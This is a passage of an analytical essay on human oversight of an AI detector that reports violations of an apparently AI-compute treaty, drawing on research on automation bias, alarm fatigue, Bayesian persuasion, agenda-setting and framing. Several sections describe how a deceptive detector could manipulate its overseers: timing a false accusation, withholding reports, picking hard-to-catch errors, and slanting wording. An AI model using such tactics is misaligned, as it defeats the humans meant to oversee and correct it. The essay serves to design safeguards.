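Restaurant inspection is closer to treaty enforcement than bail is, because a system identifies likely rule-breakers and officials decide where to go. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, worked with Boston's inspectors to compare three ways of choosing restaurants: the inspectors' own judgement, a simple average of past violations, and a machine-learning model. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) found, in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, that both algorithms predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors did, but decisions did not improve. Inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to pursue the department's other aims, and these overrides did not improve outcomes.

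The most useful evidence on wrong reports comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has scored each call from 1 to 20 and labeled some "mandatory" to investigate, which means a worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. For a time, the fault gave the tool incorrect inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

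Workers investigated 66% of all calls that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right. More than half of the underestimated calls they investigated led the agency to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the others.

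De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well in large part because the fault had not affected their other sources. They heard the calls themselves and could look up the correct records, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Most council members would have none of these advantages. In this study, "wrong" means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have produced, so a correctly calculated score can still be inaccurate for a child.

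People with their own information can also do better with a machine than either would alone. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial (sample of 4,681) in which child-protection workers had access to an algorithm while deciding which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers did not follow the predictions mechanically, and the study's simulations suggest that workers and algorithm together would outperform full automation.

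Evidence from courts and hotlines may still overstate how independent a treaty council would be. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias involves diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly involved forecasts of what someone will do. Risk scores are forecasts, and a judge can always think that a particular defendant will be the exception. A violation report is a diagnosis, so enforcers may find it harder to dismiss.

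### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals have the opposite problem to rubber-stamping. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and unsuitable doses, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The usual explanation is *alarm fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because so many are useless. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook alerts that could have prevented harm. People who dismiss alerts out of habit, like people who rubber-stamp them, aren't judging the individual case.

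A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are fatigued or careless. Depending on the study, expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. In one of the studies that Poly and colleagues cover, clinicians overrode about 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Nobody could have seen this difference from the override rates alone. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers not to rely on a single override rate. All five reviewed studies that looked for harm from inappropriate overrides found more adverse drug events.

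*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes one possible cause of alarm fatigue as cognitive overload, in which people have too much information and too little time. A council that receives a few dozen reports a year seems unlikely to have this problem. Distrust learned from false alarms is a more serious risk, because it can develop even with few reports if enough of them are wrong.

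### Why an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

In the running example, ten of the 1,000 data centres are breaking the limit. Suppose the detector reports 90% of violators and only 1% of compliant sites. It sends 9 true reports (90% of 10) and about 10 false ones (1% of 990). Although the detector misclassifies only about 11 of the 1,000 sites, slightly more than half of its reports are false.

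The general formula is Bayes' rule. If a share *p* of sites are violators, and the detector reports a share *d* of violators and a share *f* of compliant sites, then the probability that a report is true is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 1% of sites are violators (*p* = 0.01), and the AI catches 90% of them (*d* = 0.9) but also flags 1% of innocent sites (*f* = 0.01), about 48% of its reports are correct. The figure is this low because the share of violators, or *base rate*, is low. Among 1,000 sites, the AI correctly reports 9 of the 10 violators but also wrongly reports about 10 of the 990 innocent sites. Catching the tenth violator would barely help, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave only about one false report for every nine true ones.

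*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with formalising this problem for intrusion detection, and cites a large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false in the monitoring of financial trades and money laundering.

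That paper's results show why treaty designers should be wary of a detector's test performance. In one setting, its model caught 60% of suspicious accounts and flagged 15% of innocent ones, and half of its alerts were correct. But 20% of the accounts in the synthetic test data were suspicious, and the paper warns that the share would be far lower in practice. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, a detector in the running example would send 6 true reports and about 149 false ones, so only 4% would be correct.

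A successful treaty makes this worse. If deterrence works and only one violator is left, the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate will still send about ten false reports, but on average fewer than one true report. Each false report could lead to an intrusive inspection and anger a government. After a few rounds, council members might well start to dismiss reports unread, and a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to wait until they did.

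Dismissing the reports would also be a mistake. In the original example, a report raises the chance that a site is in violation from 1% to 48%, which is ample reason to investigate but far from enough to impose a penalty. A second test with the same error rates and independent errors would confirm about 8 of the 9 true reports and, on average, only 0.1 of the 10 false ones.

How the detector is tuned may therefore largely determine whether a council comes to defer to it or distrust it. People learn to ignore a detector that is wrong half the time, and they become more prone to automation bias when it is almost always right.

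### Override rate and catch rate

People often cite the *override rate*, the share of all reports that enforcers reject, as evidence that human control is real. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong reports that they reject, matters more for safety. Suppose a council receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 are wrong, and rejects 100.

| | Wrong reports rejected | Correct reports rejected | Override rate | Catch rate |
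|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 90 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 10% | 90% |
| Reviewers who reject at random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 10% |

Both councils could truthfully say they rejected one report in ten, but the second lets through 90 of the 100 false accusations and dismisses 90 real violations.

The Allegheny study is unusual because it reports both how often workers overrode the mandatory labels overall (34%) and how often they overrode the wrong ones (43%). Workers clearly responded somewhat to the labels' errors, but much of the 43% was ordinary willingness to dismiss a call, which they also showed when the label was right. The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues are a starker case. They overrode many recommendations, and most chose which ones to override no better than chance.

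The Allegheny catch rate is known only because a software fault happened to show which labels were wrong. A treaty body could not count on a similar fault and would probably have to plant false reports to measure its own catch rate.

### The errors that matter most

Deferring to the more accurate party gives the best results on average, but splitting detection from enforcement is mainly meant to protect against a detector that has gone dangerously wrong. It might be faulty, a state might have tampered with it, or the AI might have its own aims and be deceiving its users. A deceptive detector might report accurately for years and then falsely accuse one state when that would do the most harm. If that were its only false report in 1,000, the detector and a council that approved every report would both be 99.9% accurate.

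Suppose that in a given year such a detector issues a harmful false report with probability *q*, and that humans catch a share *c* of such reports. The risk that somebody acts on one is then

*q*(1 − *c*)

If a machine enforced its own verdicts, the annual risk would be *q*. Human review reduces that risk by *qc*. If *q* is 2%, a council that catches 90% of harmful false reports lowers the risk to 0.2%. With the Allegheny workers' catch rate of 43%, the risk is about 1.1%. A council that rejects one report in ten at random leaves it at 1.8%, only slightly better than the 2% risk with no council. The formula does not cover violations that the detector never reports.

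Researchers and treaty bodies can most easily measure *c* on accidental errors, but the result may be too high for errors designed to persuade. An accidental error often conflicts with something else in the file, as the Allegheny fault did, which is partly why workers could spot it. A deceptive detector could choose a false accusation that fits the evidence the council already has, and supply a plausible explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the Allegheny tool gave no explanations. They suggest that explanations might have exposed the fault, but might also have led workers to trust the tool's summary and stop examining the original data.

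A deceptive detector could also pick the kind of error that people catch least. The online workers who checked emissions figures caught 82% of clerical errors but only 31% of figures that didn't count under the rules. If accidental errors were divided equally between the two kinds, *c* would be about 57% in a test. If a deceptive detector made only the second kind, *c* would be 31%, and with *q* at 2% the remaining risk would be about 1.4% a year instead of 0.9%.

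These are inferences, since the field studies measured how people respond to faults and poor predictions, not to deliberate deception. Deceptive reports might also be easier to catch than accidental ones, provided the council has evidence the detector did not supply and enough time to examine it. To do serious harm, a false report would probably have to accuse an important state of something grave, and such a report would get far more scrutiny than a routine one, including from the accused.

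## Choosing which cases the human sees

The detector's *selection* (which cases it reports and in what order) can determine outcomes even if the council judges every report correctly. Political scientists and economists have long studied this kind of influence, and their work helps show when it is strong or weak.

### Keeping matters off the agenda

In the 1950s, the political scientist Robert Dahl studied who held power in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who got their way on actual decisions. He concluded that several competing elites shared power. An advantage of this method is that anyone can observe the outcomes (Salt Lake Community College, *The Nature of Political Power*). In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected that Dahl's method misses a second kind of power, which people exercise by keeping an issue from coming up for decision. When this works best, researchers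 have no specific decision to point to.

The CAC, a commission in New Haven, never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power, but Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to. A council's record of approving every violation report is ambiguous in the same way. The council might approve anything the detector sends, or the developers might have tuned the detector to send only reports that the council is sure to accept.

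In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz use the term "nondecision-making" for restricting decisions to "safe" issues. A council that sees only safe cases might still hold hearings, argue and reject weak reports. *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective* (2016), a review essay, describes the political equivalent as an appearance of democratic debate inside an elitist structure.

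The 1963 paper strictly defines power as requiring a threat, so by that definition a detector that withholds cases without threatening anyone has no power over the council. Withholding is closer to what Bachrach and Baratz call manipulation, in which the other party never gets a choice. The distinction hardly matters for premise 3, which only requires that the detector influence outcomes, whether or not the influence is intended. *Two Faces of Power* points out that dominant groups may be unaware of their dominance because nobody has seriously challenged it. If a detector's sensors work badly on one type of chip, violators who use that chip will stay off the council's agenda even though nobody planned it.

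### The right to decide and effective control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses an economic model to explain how someone can have *formal authority*, the right to decide, without *real authority*, effective control over what happens. In the model, whoever has the information has real authority.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be very bad for the boss. If the boss learns what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate learns this, he recommends his own favourite and she "optimally rubber-stamps" it, because choosing blindly could be much worse and their interests overlap at least partly. She could not do better with what she knows, so her approval is not a sign of laziness or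 gullibility.

If the boss is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority with probability

*e*(1 − *E*)

Suppose a council has good information of its own about 20% of cases, and the detector has good information about 90%. The council then has real authority over 20% of cases and the detector over 72% (0.9 × 0.8). In the other 8%, neither has enough information to act. If 70% of the detector's recommendations match the council's preferred outcome, the council will approve something it would have rejected with full information in about 22% of all cases (30% of 72%).

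This calculation assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing, but penalising an innocent state would be worse than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the options is harmful and the boss can check the subordinate's evidence, she keeps some leverage, since she can refuse to approve anything until he rules that option out. A council can likewise refuse to act on a report until it has evidence against the innocent explanations, but this gives it no leverage over cases it never hears about.

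The number of states on the council also matters, though it isn't clear in which direction. If every member bears the full burden of its own checking but gets only a share of the benefit, each will be tempted to leave the work to the others. But members with conflicting interests have more reason to inform themselves instead of relying on one another, though they may also be easier to play off against each other.

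The power to overrule can reduce the flow of information. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's will withhold information that would help her investigate, because an informed boss is more likely to overrule him. An AI with aims of its own and discretion over what to report could do the same, though a detector that must transmit fixed measurements could not. Subordinates may also never propose what they expect the boss to refuse, so Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often a boss overrules them is misleading, and the same problem applies to a council's override rate.

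### Steering a perfectly rational enforcer

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss loses control because she is poorly informed. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone can steer a decision-maker who understands exactly what is going on. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants only the right verdict. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and must report the results honestly.

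To apply the same example to violation reports, suppose earlier leads have narrowed a search to 100 suspicious sites, 30 of which are breaking the rules. The council doesn't know which 30, so each site has a 0.3 chance of being guilty. It penalises a site if the chance of guilt is 0.5 or more. With no further information it would penalise no sites, and with a perfect test it would penalise the 30 guilty ones.

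Now suppose that whoever designs the detector wants as many penalties as possible. The best test for this purpose flags all 30 violators and 3 in 7 of the 70 innocent sites, which is another 30. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for the council to act. It penalises 60 sites, twice the number of violators, even though it knows the test's error rates and that somebody chose those rates to maximise penalties.

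The council has no reason to ignore the flags, but it gains nothing by following them. If it never penalises anyone, it is right about the 70 innocent sites. If it follows the flags, it is right about the 30 violators and the 40 unflagged innocent sites, which also makes 70.

Bayes' rule limits how far this can go, because the council's beliefs after the test must average out to its belief beforehand. If a share *p* of sites are violators and the council acts when the chance of guilt reaches *t*, where *t* is higher than *p*, even the most cunning test can make it act against at most *p*/*t* of the sites. In the running example, with 10 violators among 1,000 data centres, the limits are:

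| Chance of guilt at which the council acts | Most sites it will act against | Innocent sites among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 90% | about 11 | about 1 |

A sensible council might order an inspection at a 10% probability of a violation but impose sanctions only at 90%. Selecting which cases the human sees can therefore cause needless inspections much more easily than wrongful sanctions. A state with influence over the detector could still benefit greatly, since an inspection is a chance to look inside a rival's data centre.

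A detector that favours inaction needs only to be uninformative, because with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 the council does nothing by default. If the detector flagged no sites, or flagged them at random, all 30 violators would escape. The council would know that about 30 of the 100 sites were guilty but would have no good reason to act against any one of them. A higher standard of proof protects innocent sites from a biased test, but it also makes it easier for a detector to protect guilty ones in this way.

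### How much the example depends on its assumptions

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows exactly how the test works. A council that wrongly believed a detector's flags to be reliable might act on much weaker evidence, and the limits in the table would no longer apply. Published error rates would help only if the detector behaved the same way in operation as it did when they were measured. The number of flags can also reveal a biased test. If a council expected 30 violators, 60 flags from a supposedly accurate test would look odd. But a real council would seldom have a good independent estimate of how many violators to expect.

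The example also assumes that the prosecutor cannot change or hide the result once the test is done. This seems unrealistic for a detector with its own aims, but relaxing the assumption does not give the detector more influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender bound in this way gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same rational receiver. Without that commitment, a detector known to favor penalties might flag every site, and a rational council would then ignore it. Freezing the detector's code before deployment therefore makes a biased test more credible, although it also lets the parties examine the code in advance and reject the bias.

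The assumption that the council has no other source of information is the easiest to change in practice. Because the council is indifferent between penalising and not penalising each flagged site, even a small amount of extra evidence would improve its decisions. Suppose an inspection always confirms a real violation and clears one in three innocent sites. Inspecting the flagged sites would clear 10 of the 30 innocent ones, so the council would penalise 50 sites instead of 60 and be right about 80 of the 100.

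However, a designer who knew about the inspections in advance could undo this gain by loosening the test so that it flags 45 innocent sites instead of 30. The inspections would clear 15, and the council would again face 30 guilty and 30 innocent sites and penalise all 60. With these numbers, if the designer expects the inspections, they make no difference unless they clear more than four in seven innocent sites. Checks are most useful if the people who design and train the detector can't predict them.

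The designer also needs to know how much evidence the council requires. Robertson adds loss aversion to the prosecutor example and shows that a prosecutor who underestimates the judge's loss aversion can't persuade the judge at all. Similarly, a test that leaves each flagged site with a 50% chance of guilt will produce no penalties if the council requires 55%. A cautious designer would aim higher and get fewer penalties. At 60%, for example, a test could produce at most 50 penalties, 20 of them against innocent sites.

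People in a laboratory experiment behaved roughly as the model predicts. Wu and Ye found in *Competition in Persuasion* that single senders chose noisy signals and that receivers generally followed them. The experiment was a stylised game, so it supports the model's logic but doesn't show how often a government would behave this way.

### Sceptical readers

A council can resist selection by treating omissions as suspicious. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) reviews models in which sellers choose which verifiable facts to give buyers. The classic result, which goes back to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, is that sufficiently sceptical buyers can get sellers to reveal everything if the sellers can withhold facts but cannot lie about them.

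Suppose a detector acts to prevent penalties. It has a file on every site, and it can withhold files but not forge them. The council assumes the worst about any site whose file is missing. The detector will then release the files of sites that kept within the limit, since this protects them. It will also release the files of sites that exceeded the limit by only 1%, because otherwise the council will treat them as serious offenders. The same reasoning applies to sites that exceeded it by 2%, and so on, until only the worst offenders' files are missing and the council can identify those sites by their missing files.

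This works only if the council knows that a file exists, can verify what it receives, knows which way the detector is biased and is willing to act on a missing file. The running example fails the last condition badly, because the detector normally files nothing on more than 980 of the 1,000 sites and the council can't treat all of them as guilty. Requiring the detector to file something for every site would change this, because a missing file would then be unusual. Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the council may not be able to verify the files it gets if the evidence has to stay inside a sealed room at the data centre.

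### Rival informants

A second source of information can also weaken the detector's influence over the human. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends the prosecutor model to several senders. Its central observation is that a rival sender can add to what the receiver knows but cannot take anything away.

In the example of the 60 flagged sites, suppose a second detector has access to the same data but wants as few penalties as possible. It only needs to prove that one of the 30 guilty sites is guilty. Only 29 of the other 59 are then guilty, just over 49%, so the council penalises only the proven violator. The first detector can bring the share back to 50% by proving that one of the innocent sites is innocent, which leaves 29 guilty sites out of 58. The second detector then has a reason to expose another violator. The exchange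 stops only when the council knows the truth about every site.

The senders in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model choose their tests simultaneously instead of taking turns, but they have the same incentive. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that two senders with exactly opposed aims will reveal everything, provided that what they stand to gain or lose is not simply proportional to the receiver's beliefs. When the senders want the same thing, full disclosure is still possible, but so are outcomes with much less disclosure, which the senders tend to prefer. A second detector with the same bias as the first may therefore add very little. In Wu and Ye's experiment, two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did, which fits the general prediction.

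Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. Every sender must be able to run any test at no cost, and the receiver must be able to absorb any amount of information without effort. Their results can fail if one sender has better access to some kinds of evidence, which is likely in treaty verification. A national intelligence service may have satellite images and informants but no access to the monitoring devices inside a data centre. A detector could also bury a rival's useful evidence under thousands of pages of irrelevant data, a tactic their model rules out. In some other economic models, competition reduces how much senders disclose.

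### Ordinary ways to select cases

Any detector needs an alarm threshold, the level of suspicion at which it sends a report, and the choice of threshold can greatly influence the agenda even without an elaborately biased test. Suppose a detector scores each site from 0 to 100 and reports scores of 80 or more. If somebody raises the threshold to 90 for one region, perhaps because the sensors there are noisy, the council stops receiving reports of violators there who score in the eighties. The reports it does receive will probably be more accurate than before.

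Results also depend on where the detector looks. Suppose two countries have five violators each, and the detector catches 80% of them in the first country, which it monitors closely, but only 20% in the second. On average, the council will hear of four violators in the first country and one in the second. Even though every report is true, the council may well conclude that the first country is the worse offender.

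The order of cases matters when the council is short of time. If it can handle 20 cases a year and the detector sends 60, the 40 at the bottom of the queue go unreviewed. Aghion and Tirole list overload among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and a detector can overload the council by reporting too much.

They also show that bosses check less when a decision is urgent. If a report arrives two days before a forbidden training run finishes, the council has to either act on it without checking or let the run finish. In principle, a subordinate with something to hide could delay a proposal until there was no time to examine it, although the delay might arouse suspicion. Company directors who first get involved when they receive the annual report usually have to approve it.

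The last option is to report nothing. This requires no forged evidence or explanation, and nobody on the council has to believe anything false about a particular site.

### Why missing reports are hard to notice

A false report is relatively easy to investigate because it names a site and the accused government has a strong reason to object. The council can learn a great deal by inspecting that site. If the detector misses a violator, the violator won't complain and the other states won't know about the violation. Override rates and catch rates don't reveal the miss either, because they cover only reports that somebody sent. Even a council whose members make no omission errors would have no report about the violator's site to review.

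If the detector reports only five of the ten violators in the running example, the other five are among the 995 unreported sites. If the council inspected 50 of these sites at random, it would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the missed violators, assuming inspections never miss a violation.

Finding one missed violator would not show that the detector was biased, since every detector misses some cases. Suppose five of the ten violators belong to one country and five to another. If the detector missed five at random, there would be less than a 1% chance that all five came from the same country, so a council that found all five and saw that they did could be fairly sure something was wrong. But if it found only two, there would be a 44% chance that they came from the same country by coincidence. The council would need to find most of the missing violators itself before the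 pattern meant much, and at that point it would have little need for the detector.

### A power to block more than to accuse

Premise 3 is right about selection wherever the council depends on the detector to learn of violations. Selection gives the detector nearly a veto over enforcement, but much less power to start it. The council can test an accusation by demanding more evidence, ordering an inspection or hearing the accused, but it has no reason to do any of this for an unreported site that nobody else suspects.

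A veto that hides five violators out of ten still leaves the council knowing more than it would with no detector. But if those five all belong to one side, the other side would have to abandon its forbidden training runs while its rival finished its own, and states that complied would have held back because of a treaty that restrained only some of the parties. For a government that fears falling behind, this could be worse than having no treaty.

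The treaty's design determines how much of this power the detector has. It has less when the inspecting party draws samples at random, as in Cankaya's scheme. In the running example, its power to block is nearly complete unless whistleblowers or intelligence services know about the same sites. These conclusions rest mainly on mathematical models, with some support from laboratory games. Measuring the effect in a real institution would require a count of unreported cases, which the institution usually doesn't have.

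## How the wording of a report changes the decision

A detector that reports every violator can still influence what happens to them by how it describes them. In a widely used 1993 definition, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, the political scientist Robert Entman wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of reality and "make them more salient in a communicating text", to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. Entman meant the choice of facts within a text, which is separate from which sites the detector reports.

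Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things. In *equivalence framing*, two texts give the same information in different words, such as "a 10% chance of failure" and "a 90% chance of success". In *emphasis framing*, the texts stress different facts, which may all be true. It is a mistake to decide differently because of equivalent wording, but someone who responds to emphasis may be reasoning well from a one-sided file, so thinking harder about the file won't necessarily help.

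### The disease problem

The best-known example of equivalence framing comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

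More than 40 studies have found the same framing effect, though its size varies with the task. Critics point out that the two versions aren't quite equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. Some of the effect may therefore come from what the description leaves out.

McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on framing in moral judgements, with 49,564 participants. When different people read different versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, enough to move a group from 50% approval to about 69%. The results showed signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

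Expertise does not seem to protect people much from framing effects. Experiments with 1,337 people, including financial advisers at a trade union and leaders in a hospital and a local government organisation, found framing effects in every sample. Valerie Reyna and colleagues reported in 2014 that American intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than college students and were more confident in their choices. The agents resemble the people who would read violation reports, but they answered hypothetical questions with no evidence to consult.

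### Two accurate reports on the same site

Suppose the detector in the running example has data on Site 417, whose largest training run seems to have exceeded the limit by 4%. The meters have a margin of error of 6%. Nine hours of power records are missing because of a regional power cut, which also interrupted the records at three nearby sites. The detector puts the chance of a violation at 48%, compared with 1% for an average site. It could send the council this report:

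> Suspected breach at Site 417. This site is 48 times as likely as an average site to have broken the limit. Its largest training run was an estimated 4% over, and nine hours of power records are missing. Recommended action: send inspectors immediately.

Or it could send this one:

> **Measurement discrepancy at Site 417.** This site is more likely than not to have complied. The estimated excess of 4% is within the meters' 6% margin of error. A regional power cut interrupted records here and at three nearby sites. The recommended action is to continue routine monitoring.

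Every statement in both reports is true, but the reports encourage opposite decisions. Which one is misleading depends on what the council is deciding. If it orders inspections whenever the chance of a violation is above 10%, it should inspect Site 417, and the reassuring report would wrongly discourage an inspection. If it is considering sanctions and requires a 90% chance, the accusing report could lead it to impose them when that threshold hasn't been met.

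The only difference between the reports that is pure equivalence framing is whether they give the chance of a breach or the chance of compliance. The other differences are mostly in emphasis. The headline frames the kind of problem for readers before they see any evidence, much as the phrase "unaccounted for" did in reports on Iraq's weapons. The comparison with an average site sounds alarming mainly because violations are rare, while the comparison with the margin of error makes the same measurement sound trivial. The accusing report leaves out the power cut, the obvious innocent explanation for the missing records. Each recommendation also gives the council a default, so a member who wants to do something else has to argue for it.

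### Words for probability

The reassuring report is also vague. "More likely than not to have complied" could mean a 48% chance of a violation or a 2% chance, and a council with a 10% threshold needs to know which.

Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, described how readers interpret the same words of probability differently in "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964). A 1951 American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. He proposed giving such words fixed meanings, with "probable" meaning about 75%, give or take 12 points.

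A detector could exploit this vagueness without making a false statement. Using numbers instead of words removes the ambiguity, but a number can pull readers' own estimates towards it, as happened with the pathologists who saw an AI's tumour-cell counts.

The AI's stated certainty also affects how sure readers feel. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants rated confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Explaining the AI's verdict or its uncertainty did not change their confidence. The small effect of certainty is desirable if the AI is certain for good reasons, but a detector that is wrong and sounds certain would raise readers' confidence just as much.

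### How AI systems slant true facts

Language models often add their own framing. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined news summaries by 27 models and found that they often contained more framing than those written by people.

Giving a model a goal makes its wording more slanted. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this with 160 scenarios in which an institution advises someone on a decision, each with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal such as increasing enrolment, but with no instruction to mislead.

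The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The largest shift in the balance between favourable and unfavourable facts amounted to less than a tenth of a fact per summary. But every model put favourable facts earlier and described the evidence in words that suited the goal. On a scale from −1 to 1, the wording moved towards the goal by 0.15 to 0.30. A rule that violation reports must include all the relevant facts would therefore catch little of this slant. The scores do not measure how much the summaries would have changed readers' minds.

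### How far summaries move readers

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries moved attitudes toward their stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms also moved support for related policies by 0.23 standard deviations, but those that stressed benefits had no significant effect on policy support. Because the comparison group saw no summary, these figures include the effect of whatever people learned from the summaries as well as the effect of emphasis.

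Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. AI summaries changed the overall sentiment of their source in about 26% of cases. The researchers then recruited 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals.

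The researchers chose extreme examples for that test, such as summaries that turned a negative review into a positive one. Outright reversals are rare. In an earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), no model turned more than 2.2% of product reviews from negative to positive, or more than 1.8% from positive to negative. The most common change was from positive to neutral. The 84% should be read as an estimate of the effect a badly distorted summary can have, which is relevant to a detector that distorts on purpose.

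Neither experiment shows what happens when people also see the evidence behind a summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave 278 Americans a product description, then an AI summary and a set of customer reviews in either order. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. On average, the summary moved ratings by 0.64 points in the direction of its verdict.

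The study's estimates imply that a negative summary lowered the average rating by about 1.5 points if people read it before the reviews, but by only 0.6 if they read it afterwards. Positive summaries raised ratings by about 0.3 points when read first and 0.2 when read afterwards. Negative summaries may have had a larger effect partly because sellers' descriptions had already made the products sound good, which left more room for ratings to fall. Still, a violation report is a negative summary that people usually read before any other evidence, and summaries of that kind had the most influence in the study.

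When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews moved ratings about twice as far as the summary did. A council could presumably correct some of a report's slant in the same way, but only if it can read the underlying measurements rather than just a verdict from a sealed audit.

### Explanations and conversations

A fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict more believable. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after an AI told them whether each was true. Some participants also read explanations by GPT-3, an early language model. Its explanations for wrong verdicts were more convincing than its honest ones. One plausible reason is that a deceptive explanation can include whatever sounds best, whether or not it fits the facts.

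Professionals who can check the evidence are harder to mislead, at least about accusations. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported as possible scams. One group of 56 security analysts saw the AI's verdict and reasons for each of 25 emails, and a control group of 52 worked without the AI. Bono, who works for Microsoft, planted one false accusation and one false all-clear in each queue, with reasons that didn't obviously conflict with the email.

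When the AI wrongly flagged harmless emails as malicious, analysts agreed with it 54% of the time. The control group wrongly judged 48% of the same kind of emails malicious, and the difference was not significant. The AI's false all-clears had a much larger effect. Analysts with the AI missed 46% of the threats it had cleared, compared with 17% in the control group.

Some of this extra trust was reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that the AI's all-clears were 95% accurate and its accusations only 80%. The AI also put the emails it classified as malicious first, whereas the control group saw emails in random order. Even so, the result fits the pattern with selection, where the detector has more power to protect the guilty than to get the innocent punished. Analysts also spent longer on malicious emails when they had the AI, so an accusation may draw more scrutiny than an all-clear.

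A detector that answers the council's questions would have more opportunities to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite competitive debaters moved people's agreement with a British policy proposal by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

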